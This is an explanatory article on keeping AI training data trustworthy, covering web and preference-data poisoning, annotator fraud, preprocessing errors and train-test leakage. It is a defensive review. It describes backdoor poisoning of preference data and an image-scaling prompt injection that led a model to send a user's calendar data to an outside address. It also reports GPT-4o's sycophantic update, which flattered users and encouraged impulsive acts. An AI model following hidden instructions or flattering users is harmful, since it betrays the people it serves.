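TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes why protesters deliberately corrupt the data that companies scrape. They consider it misuse for companies to train on creative work while artists and authors are still contesting the companies' right to do so. They hope that if scraped data make models less reliable, companies will have less reason to scrape or to build ever larger models.

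TechRadar sympathises with their frustration but objects that the harm would spread. Large companies filter their data, so they are difficult targets. Hospitals and banks often use models with narrower datasets and fewer checks, and an error there could do more damage than a wrong answer about history. Chatbots already make plenty of mistakes, and more false text would add to them.

The objection is strongest for false text that anyone might collect. If someone publishes wrong doses to punish a large AI company, the hospital group, which has fewer people to check its data, may collect them too. The objection is weaker for a picture altered with Nightshade, which mainly affects those who train on that artist's work. An artist who never gave permission can reasonably argue that the collector should bear the risk.

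TechRadar gives no example of a commercial model that the movement has damaged. Carlini and colleagues showed in an experiment that 1,000 planted pictures can change an image model, but they used a different method and added the pictures to the training data themselves.

### What a collector can do, and what it costs

Checking hashes at download prevents split-view poisoning if the content was clean when the curator collected it, but it also discards much good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 images for Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, though almost all of them had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing its pictures or saving them in another format.

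A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image looks nearly the same, would accept most of those pictures. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash. Another option is to accept a changed image only if the domain still has the same owner. This would keep most resized pictures and reject those on repurchased domains, though it would miss hacked sites. The NSA also recommends that curators regularly revisit their lists and review or remove anything that has changed, which takes staff time for as long as people use the list.

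Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the snapshot itself contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over a full day. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, a single edit has only a small chance of being live when the copying program arrives, and the share of articles protected is about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would do better than this.

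They also suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, editors catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that survive to a fifth. A day's delay hardly matters for training data, but the method still depends on someone noticing the error, and a plausible but wrong dose on a rarely visited page could easily last longer.

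The hospital group can't change Wikipedia's procedure, but it can use an older snapshot and remove any passage that editors had deleted by the next one. This requires twice the storage and would also remove some passages that editors deleted for other reasons. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added user text as riskier. A collector could also remove all comments, but would lose useful discussions, such as answers on technical forums.

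No trusted original exists for most of the web, so the NSA recommends looking for agreement across sites. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This check makes an attack harder but discards accurate information that only one site has published, such as a newly discovered drug interaction. The check also fails if the collector counts domains instead of independent sources. A Pravda story on 50 of the network's sites would seem well supported, even though all 50 copies might come from one Telegram post.

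Lists of approved or blocked sources take less work to apply. A block list can remove the known Pravda domains, but its maintainers have to find each new one. An approved list protects better but loses much more coverage. Its maintainers must also keep it up to date, since an approved domain can expire and change hands. Approving a site also means accepting its comments unless the collector removes them. Carlini and colleagues consider any general judgement about which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". The hospital group can do better in its own field, because a pharmacist can name the regulators and journals whose dosing advice it should accept.

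The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. The hospital group could follow this advice for the data it collects itself and fine-tune only on its own logs, contractors' answers and approved guidelines. The fine-tuning data would then lack the web's coverage of rare drugs and everyday language, and the group would still depend on the web text used to train the model it starts from.

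## Collecting labels, ratings and feedback from people

The hospital group can avoid crawling the web, but it still needs its contractors' labels and its clinicians' ratings of the finished model. Annotators, the people who label or rank data, have legitimate access to it and can do harm even with limited control over it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers the most realistic attacker to be one who can change only which answer is marked as preferred, not the question or the answers themselves.

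A false choice is hard to prove because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses. If a careful judge would prefer answer A with probability p, the annotator chooses A with probability

θp + (1 − θ)/2

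Suppose 60% of the labels for a question favour A. Annotators could be careful every time and split 60–40 (θ = 1, p = 0.6), or they could guess half the time and split 70–30 when they are careful (θ = 0.5, p = 0.7). The labels look the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues add that a company can't judge an annotator by the finished model's performance, because training mixes data from many sources.

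### From instructions to audit

The first step is to write instructions. If the hospital group asks only for "the better answer", one honest contractor may prefer detail and another brevity. The instructions should specify which qualities take priority, for example that an answer with the right dose always beats one with a wrong dose. They should also let contractors report that they can't tell which answer is better.

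Honest people may still change how they judge during a long session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with the annotator's state and whether the reward model then learns the shift. Giving each contractor the questions in a different random order would at least stop fatigue during one afternoon from affecting every label for the same drug.

Next, two people label the same items without seeing each other's work. Suppose two contractors each mark 1,000 answers as dangerous or safe, with these results:

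| | Second contractor: dangerous | Second contractor: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contractor: dangerous | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First contractor: safe | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, but mostly because safe answers are so common. If each had marked a random 10% as dangerous, they would still have agreed on

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

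κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A kappa of 0.44 is poor here because, as the table shows, when one contractor calls an answer dangerous, the other agrees only half the time. If each contractor had marked half the answers as dangerous, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so the group should keep the table of counts as well as the kappa.

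*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of good practice. Five of its authors labelled 120 model responses without seeing one another's labels or the responses' rewards. On average, each pair agreed exactly on 85.1% of labels, and the paper also reports chance-corrected statistics. The authors knew the project and had practised on calibration examples, so newly hired contractors might agree less.

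Agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, since two people can make the same mistake. To test correctness directly, the group collecting the labels can mix in known-answer items, which are questions whose answers it already knows, and check how each contractor does on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that these items need answers that are certain and must look like ordinary items. In their experiment with 90 annotators, realistic items separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious items that stated which option to select.

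They recommend a few tens of items, or up to a hundred, because annotators can game a smaller set. More items help less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because a contractor who wants the bonus for as little work as possible can reduce effort until it is just enough to pass. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who deserves a bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of items, n. In Liu and colleagues' model, where contractors adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

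A known-answer test can also completely miss a selective falsifier. Suppose a contractor lies only about one drug, which appears in 0.5% of questions. The chance that 50 randomly chosen items include none about that drug is

(1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Even if one comes up, the contractor still scores 98%. As with errors in the pharmacy log, the group would need about 600 random items for a 95% chance of finding a case this rare. It would do better to write several items for each high-risk drug and score each drug separately.

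A pharmacist then adjudicates disagreements without knowing who gave which label. Because the hospital group has every question labelled twice, a lone labeller who falsifies answers will usually disagree with an honest colleague, and the false label will reach the pharmacist. Many projects can't afford to label everything twice. If only a tenth of the questions get a second label, about nine in ten of the false labels will have no other label to conflict with. If the pharmacist finds two answers equally good, the group should record a tie instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

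The final step is to audit each annotator's labels. If the pharmacist overrules a contractor on 5 labels in 1,000, that is an excellent record unless all five concern the same drug, so the audit has to break down each person's errors by subject. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected people's judgements about privacy and required a written explanation for each. A model checked each explanation against the annotator's choice, and the researchers manually reviewed annotators who gave poor explanations and removed some of them. This can catch careless work, but a dishonest contractor may write a convincing reason for a false label.

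Data collectors can also ask the same person the same question twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares such self-consistency checks with expert review for cases where no correct answer exists. Repeated questions cost less than expert review and can expose guessing, but not someone who lies the same way both times.

### What poisoned preferences do to a model

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They altered a share of a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred whenever a secret trigger was present. They trained reward models on the altered data, then used those models to train language models. The table shows the results for reward models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

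| Poisoned share | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the final language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning only 0.5% of the conversations, or 212, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. But compromising the final model took about ten times as much poisoned data. One likely reason is that the attacker can't choose what the language model writes in the second phase, so the reward model can only reinforce harmful answers that the language model produces. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the process is robust to false labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

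They thought 5% was probably impractical for an attacker, but that depends on the size of the workforce. If 20 contractors share the work equally, each supplies 5% of the labels. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. Giving those two jobs to different people, as Clark and Wilson's principle would require, would make the attack harder.

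Later researchers often used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention a chosen company or political subject after a trigger. The average rise in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points across the models. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. Without the trigger, the average change in mentions was less than 3 points for 21 of the models, so ordinary use would probably not reveal the attack.

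Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, r, and fitted a formula to f, the share of answers that mentioned the target. For Llama-3-8b and the car company Tesla, it was

ln f = 143r − 7.4

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their formula doesn't support this. With 0.1% poison, it predicts that mentions rise from about 0.06% to 0.07% of answers.

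Other attacks need less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and others in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add many false preferences. The share needed depends on the training method, the attacker's choice of examples and what counts as success, so no single percentage can serve as a safe limit.

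Ordinary users can also poison preference data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the poisoned votes.

The effect was usually much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False news and claims about invented animals didn't appear at the usual amounts of poisoned data. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of answers were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact.

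They also found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for other kinds of training. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share mattered more, because training twice on data with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%. But the second round only repeated the same examples, so this is weak evidence about the effect of adding new ones.

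*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also finds a gap between learning a preference and acting on it. The study poisoned 10% of preference pairs to make models criticise AI when the subject came up. The models learned to assign higher probability to the poisoned answers, but this only partly carried over to their replies to new prompts. Their benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had a reason to keep the poisoned data.

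Some training uses a fixed rule instead of preference labels to score the model's answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves an annotator nothing to corrupt. The hospital group could use such a rule to score unit conversions, but not to judge whether a warning is clear to a patient. The group would also have to check the rule.

Poisoned preferences are difficult to detect. Rando and Tramèr note that searching for harmful text doesn't work, because safety datasets contain harmful prompts and answers on purpose. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that use reward scores to find poisoned pairs in data for image generation. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs, the detectors found at most 8.6% of poisoned ones, which is little better than picking pairs at random. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 300 poisoned, such a detector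 would flag about 26 poisoned pairs and 485 clean ones. Another attack or data type might be easier to detect.

Training methods designed for unreliable labels may not help much either. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, one reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. *The Alignment Illusion* observes that most of these methods assume random noise, whereas an attacker's labels all push the model in the same direction.

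### When a model does the annotator's work

Annotators may also hand their work to a language model without saying so. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. One suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to be counted, and many others may have gone unnoticed, so the share of workers who use models could be lower or higher than 44%. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% reported seeing such answers. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of online workers relied on models for writing tasks, and a later study in which 34% of participants admitted using them for open questions.

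The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues to spot AI-written answers. The most common were AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, such as warning workers or disabling copy and paste. When they suspected that a model had written answers, 25 researchers excluded those answers, but six kept them without any special treatment.

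If contractors secretly use a model to answer questions, the dataset's provenance is wrong even if the answers are good, because they are recorded as human judgements. It also makes the agreement check less reliable. If two contractors paste every question into the same model, their labels could match perfectly, giving a kappa of 1, even if the model gets 10% of the questions wrong. The hospital group should therefore be suspicious of very high agreement on difficult questions, especially if the explanations are also worded similarly.

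Openly using a model may produce better labels than a crowd of online workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Agreement between models and people closely followed agreement among people, on both easy and difficult tasks. The 165 online workers agreed less with the human labels than the models did, even though the researchers had blocked copying and pasting to discourage model use. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) also cites several studies in which models matched or beat online workers, but cautions that these mostly involved assigning labels, not writing or complex judgement.

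A model annotator can still learn from bad human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a small model to annotate preferences, using human data in which 5–20% of the labels were poisoned. As the poisoned share rose, the annotator increasingly labelled harmful answers as better, and the larger model trained on its labels acquired the same bias. A bad model annotator can affect the entire dataset rather than only the questions one contractor handles. The hospital group could use a model as a third opinion beside its two contractors if it records which labels came from the model and which version produced them.

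### Exposure and alteration at a labelling company

A company that supplies contractors may also store its clients' questions, instructions and labels. Besides false labels, Batzolis and colleagues list the exposure of annotators' data and attacks through the labelling platform as risks. If an intruder only copies the hospital group's files, the breach harms confidentiality but does not change the labels.

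A leak can still make later corruption easier. If the stolen files include the known-answer items, a dishonest contractor can learn the answers and pass every test, so the group should replace those items. If the intruder could also edit files, the group should compare the company's labels with copies the group received and hashed before the break-in. Labels created during the break-in have no trustworthy earlier copy, so a pharmacist would need to check a new sample of them.

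### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can mislead training even if every vote is genuine. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are often useful, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

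An invented example shows how a change in weight can reverse a model's preference. Suppose a doctor proposes a wrong dose, and training scores two possible replies on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Main signal | User votes | Total if votes count for 20% | Total if votes count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the doctor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Agrees with the doctor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

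Training favours the correction at the first weight and the wrong dose at the second. Hashes and signatures on the vote log would not reveal the problem, because nobody changed the log. The votes record what people liked, and training misuses them as a measure of what was right.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy in deployment. It also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they can share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

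It is uncertain how much of the change came from the votes. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said other changes in the update, including those to memory, may have contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat it as a reason to block one. The hospital group could let clinicians' votes influence the wording and length of answers, but a pharmacist should decide whether a dose is correct.

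## Processing data from loading to splitting

Once the hospital group has its logs and labels, its own programs start changing them. Hashes help less here than in storage because almost every step is supposed to change the file. A hash can show that the file changed but not whether the change was correct, so each step needs its own test.

| Step | What must hold | Usual failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
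| Loading | The file delivers all of its data and runs nothing | The file carries code, or the download stops early | Open it on an isolated machine; compare its size and hash with the supplier's |
| Parsing | Each value keeps its meaning | Patient 00417 becomes 417 | Convert a sample back and compare it with the original |
| Cleaning | Every change follows a written rule | A guess replaces a missing dose | Keep the old value and count the changes |
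| Deduplication | Each event appears once | Near-copies stay, or separate events merge | Inspect matched pairs; try the method on data without duplicates |
| Filtering | Bad records go and good ones stay | Rare but correct doses disappear | Add known good and known bad records to a copy |
| Transformation | The new form means the same as the old | A script converts a dose twice | Run examples with known answers |
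| Joining | Each record finds its one correct partner | Records without a partner disappear | Account for every record number |
| Splitting | The test data stay out of training | One patient appears in both sets | Search for shared patients, copies and dates |

### Loading and parsing

Opening a dataset can run code supplied by whoever prepared it. Some datasets are serialised, meaning that objects from a program's memory have been saved to a file so that another program can rebuild them. Some serialisation formats, such as Python's pickle, can store instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Other datasets come with a loading script, a small program that runs on the user's computer to fetch and arrange the data.

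Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an uploaded dataset ran code on one of its data-processing machines in July 2026. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public datasets.

The simplest defence is a data-only format such as CSV or Parquet, which holds values but no instructions. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, the hospital group can convert it once on an isolated worker, a machine that has no network access and can write only to one folder. The worker should hold no credentials, because code that finds a storage key could use it to change other datasets. These measures limit what a hostile file can do, but they don't check its contents. A data-only file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

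After loading a file, a program has to interpret it, and a mistake here can make a later check pass when it should fail. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an audit of public brain-scan collections. One source stores each picture column by column. A program that expects rows flips the picture across its diagonal, so it no longer matches copies in other collections. An auditor who didn't notice would find no overlap and might conclude that the collections were independent. Searching first for a pair known to be identical would expose the error.

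### Cleaning and deduplication

Cleaning fixes or removes broken values, but a rule that seems reasonable can create new errors. Suppose half of a drug's recorded doses are 5 mg for children and half are 50 mg for adults. A script that fills missing doses with the average would enter 27.5 mg, which nobody prescribed. The script should leave missing doses blank, or at least mark the filled-in values as estimates.

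Comparing hashes finds only exact duplicates. In one of the brain-scan collections, Vangala and colleagues found that 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. In the most widely used collection, many copies had a different size or compression, so their hashes differed.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but here it tolerated too much. With a common setting, it flagged 93% of the test images in a set of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates. Medical scans of the same body part look so alike in outline that different patients' images get similar hashes. Vangala and colleagues instead shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and measured the correlation between every pair:

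ρ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two images, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A brightened copy still has a correlation near 1 with the original. At a threshold of 0.98, the method matched 460 of the 1,600 test images with a training image. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, which suggests that most matches were real copies rather than similar-looking patients.

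The audit also found that 82.9% of the second collection was also in the first, so researchers who merged the two would count most of the second collection's scans twice. Those who trained on one and tested on the other would not have an independent test set.

Two entries in a pharmacy log with the same patient, drug, dose and date may be one event that the system exported twice, or two doses that the patient received. Only a unique number for each dispensing event can distinguish these cases, so the pharmacy has to assign one when it creates the record.

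### What filters catch and what they discard

Quality filters are meant to remove bad text without anyone reading it. The simplest apply rules, such as a minimum length. Others use a quality classifier, a model that learns from examples of good and bad text and scores each document. The filter keeps documents that score above a threshold. A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Anomaly detection flags records unlike the rest, such as one with a dose far above the usual range.

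None of these methods checks whether a statement is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) applied the quality classifier behind DCLM-baseline, an open training dataset, to corrupted text from the protest project Poison Fountain. The classifier put 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw web crawl. Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a crawl were text of this kind. After filtering, their share would be

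0.001 × 0.426 / (0.001 × 0.426 + 0.999 × 0.112) ≈ 0.38%

The filter would remove more than half of the corrupted documents but nearly quadruple their share, because it would remove an even larger fraction of the other documents. Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, so the 11.2% partly reflects how poor the average page is. Comparing each poisoned dataset with a clean version of itself avoids this problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* made this comparison for three published attacks and found that survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues found that filters that assess whole pages also let through false comments below good articles.

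Perplexity filters, which remove improbable text, do badly against fluent poisoned text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers written by a model had an average perplexity of 7.8, while clean answers averaged 14.1, so a filter would mostly remove clean answers. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random. The test used only 100 examples of each kind, but a much larger sample would be unlikely to show that the filter is useful.

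Another approach removes the examples that a model finds hardest to learn, on the theory that it learns ordinary tasks faster than a backdoor. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Removing the hardest half eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, which would leave about 52 among the remaining 5,000, a slightly higher share than before. The attack taught the model to refuse certain requests, and refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, which may explain why the theory failed here.

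Filters can catch poisoned data when an attacker makes no effort to disguise it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an Nvidia quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to make their text look natural, and they expect further work could make it harder to detect.

Knowing the attack in advance doesn't guarantee a successful defence either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-level defences, including some for a defender who knows both the method and the target. One was a classifier trained on examples of the poison. It had to choose among several categories and was only about 30% accurate, though that was better than chance. The study concludes that poisoning can survive data-level defences.

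Filters also discard good data. Suppose the hospital group removes any dose more than ten times the median for its drug. If 300 patients with a rare disease need twenty times the median, the filter removes all 300 correct entries but keeps a false entry at five times the median. The group can measure both errors by adding 100 known false entries and 100 correct but unusual ones to a copy of the log, then counting how many of each kind the filter removes.

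Poison that a filter misses may still change the model, so counting removals isn't enough. *TraceGuard* (2026) therefore evaluates a filter's removals separately from their effect on training, and compares the resulting model with one trained under the same attack without the defence. The hospital group could do the same with a small model before relying on a filter for a large one.

### Whether several defences work together

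If two filters each miss 20% of the poison and their errors are independent, together they miss only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

But two filters that both look for unnatural text tend to miss the same fluent documents, so the combined figure could stay close to 20%. Together, they would also discard more good data than either filter alone.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of defences interact. They started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code. After they dropped those that handled only tabular data or would not run, 14 remained whose results they could reproduce. They used 11 of these in the experiments and tried more than 700 combinations. The defences covered several risks, including poisoning, privacy and evasion (an attacker altering an input to a finished model).

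Adversarial training, one defence against evasion, exposes the model to altered inputs during training. How well it combined with a defence against poisoning depended heavily on the stage at which the poisoning defence acted. Combining adversarial training with a filter that removed outliers from the data beforehand greatly improved the measures for both defences. A poisoning defence that repaired the model after training conflicted with adversarial training.

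Order also mattered in some combinations. Filtering outliers and adding a watermark (a hidden mark that lets developers prove a model is theirs) worked equally well in either order. But when the researchers added a defence at a later stage, the results were better if the filter had come first.

These findings come from one small image model and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, so they are weak evidence about text filters. Some of the weaker interactions may also be noise. Sharma and colleagues count a 2% change as an interaction, but when they reproduced earlier results, they accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. The hospital group should test its own combination of defences in the order it plans to use them, instead of adding up the published results for each one.

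### Transforming pictures, units and text

Developers often shrink pictures before a model receives them. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each small block and ignores the others. If a program reduces the width and height to a quarter, only one pixel in sixteen survives:

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

If software shrinks an image by keeping one pixel in sixteen, an attacker can set the kept pixels so that they form a different picture after shrinking. At full size the other pixels dominate, so a person sees nothing wrong. More complex methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, which an attacker can also exploit.

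*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates attacks on deployed systems, including the command-line tool, web interface and API for Google's Gemini, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI assistant Genspark. Shrinking the pictures revealed instructions that were invisible at full size. In the command-line demonstration, which used a setting that approved the model's actions without asking the user, the model followed the instructions and sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice because it displayed the original picture instead of the smaller one.

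These attacks targeted finished models, but Trail of Bits notes that earlier researchers used image scaling to poison training data for older vision systems. A contractor might carefully check a large photograph of a 5 mg tablet and approve its label. If the shrunken copy used for training shows a 50 mg tablet, the model learns the wrong association.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or else showing users exactly what the model receives. It advises against searching for a safe shrinking method, because other methods may be vulnerable in different ways. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, so a preview made with one library may not match the training picture made with another. The hospital group should shrink its pictures first, show contractors the resulting files, and train on those same files. Thinkst's *Weaponizing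 Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a conference talk listing, mentions audio conversion as another preprocessing step that can reveal hidden instructions.

Text conversion can change a dose even when nobody has tampered with the data. Many systems write micrograms as "µg". If a program reads the file with the wrong character encoding, the table that links stored bytes to characters, the unit can become "Âµg". A cleaning script that deletes unfamiliar characters then leaves "g", and 50 micrograms becomes 50 grams, a million times as much. A range check would catch that error, but it might miss a smaller one, such as "2,5 mg" becoming 25 mg because a script deleted the decimal comma.

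A correct conversion can also cause errors if it runs twice. If a job fails halfway and an engineer restarts it, 5,000 µg may become 5 mg and then 0.005 mg. Storing the unit beside each value lets the script avoid converting values already in milligrams. The group should also test every new version of the script on a few doses whose correct conversions are known, including some written with unusual characters.

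### Joining and reconciling the records

Joining combines records from different sources, for example by adding each patient's age and weight to the pharmacy log. Many joins drop a record that has no match in the other source. To detect this, the hospital group needs to count its records at every step.

| Step | Records in | Removed for a recorded reason | Records out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 988,000 |
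| Filtering | 988,000 | 30,000 | 958,000 |
| Joining with the patient register | 958,000 | 0 | 951,400 |

The batch should contain

1,000,000 − 12,000 − 30,000 = 958,000 records

but only 951,400 remain, so 6,600 losses need an explanation. The counts place the problem at the join, but the cause may lie earlier. One hospital's patient numbers might begin with zeros that the parser removed, so that 00417 in the register no longer matches 417 in the log.

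The missing records are only 0.66% of the original batch, but if they all come from one hospital with 7,000 entries, the group has lost 94% of that hospital's data. If that hospital treats most of the group's kidney patients, the model will learn little about their doses. The group should hold back the batch until it knows which records are missing.

Errors can also offset one another in the totals. If 8,000 records had no match in the register and 1,400 others matched two rows, the join would lose 8,000 records and add 1,400 copies, and the net loss would still be 6,600. Each record number should therefore appear exactly once, either in the final batch or in a list of rejected records with a reason. That check doesn't cover the records' contents, so the group should also compare the doses in the remaining records with those in the original log.

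### Splitting the data and train-test leakage

Train-test leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data, which usually makes the model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage affected 294 papers. They divide it into eight types:

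- There is no test set, processing uses the training and test data together, the choice of input variables uses both, or duplicates appear in both.
- The model uses information that it shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure medicine when predicting high blood pressure.
- The test data come from before the training data, depend on them (for example, through shared patients), or don't represent the people or cases that the claim concerns.

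A later count by the same researchers, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the researchers call the total a vast underestimate, which is plausible because most fields have had no systematic review. But the total can't show how common leakage is across science, since reviewers may choose fields where they expect trouble.

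Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research that predicts civil wars. Only 12 papers met their criteria, which included sharing complete code and data. They found errors in four, which were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Correcting the errors removed nearly all the complex models' advantage. In one paper, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

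"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" recommends a 21-question form in which researchers justify how they split the data and chose their variables. The form would have detected the leakage in all four civil war prediction papers, but those errors were already known when it was tested. Reviewers also can't verify the answers without the code and data.

Some types of leakage matter more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran the same analysis with and without leakage on up to 2,047 tabular datasets. Scaling variables before splitting, a textbook mistake, changed AUC by no more than 0.005, while choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average. Duplicates most affected models that can memorise individual records.

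Roth's result seems to conflict with the civil-war study, where one paper went wrong by filling missing values in the training and test data together. Roth's listed experiments include no separate test of filling missing values. Estimating a missing value can draw on much more of the test data than calculating an average does, so both results may be right. Roth leaves open whether his findings apply to text and images.

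Removing duplicate images may not fully separate the training and test data. After Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 leaked brain scans, the average score of nine kinds of model changed by less than one percentage point. This small change may not mean that the leakage was harmless, because 95.5% of the test images they could trace still came from patients who also appeared in the training data.

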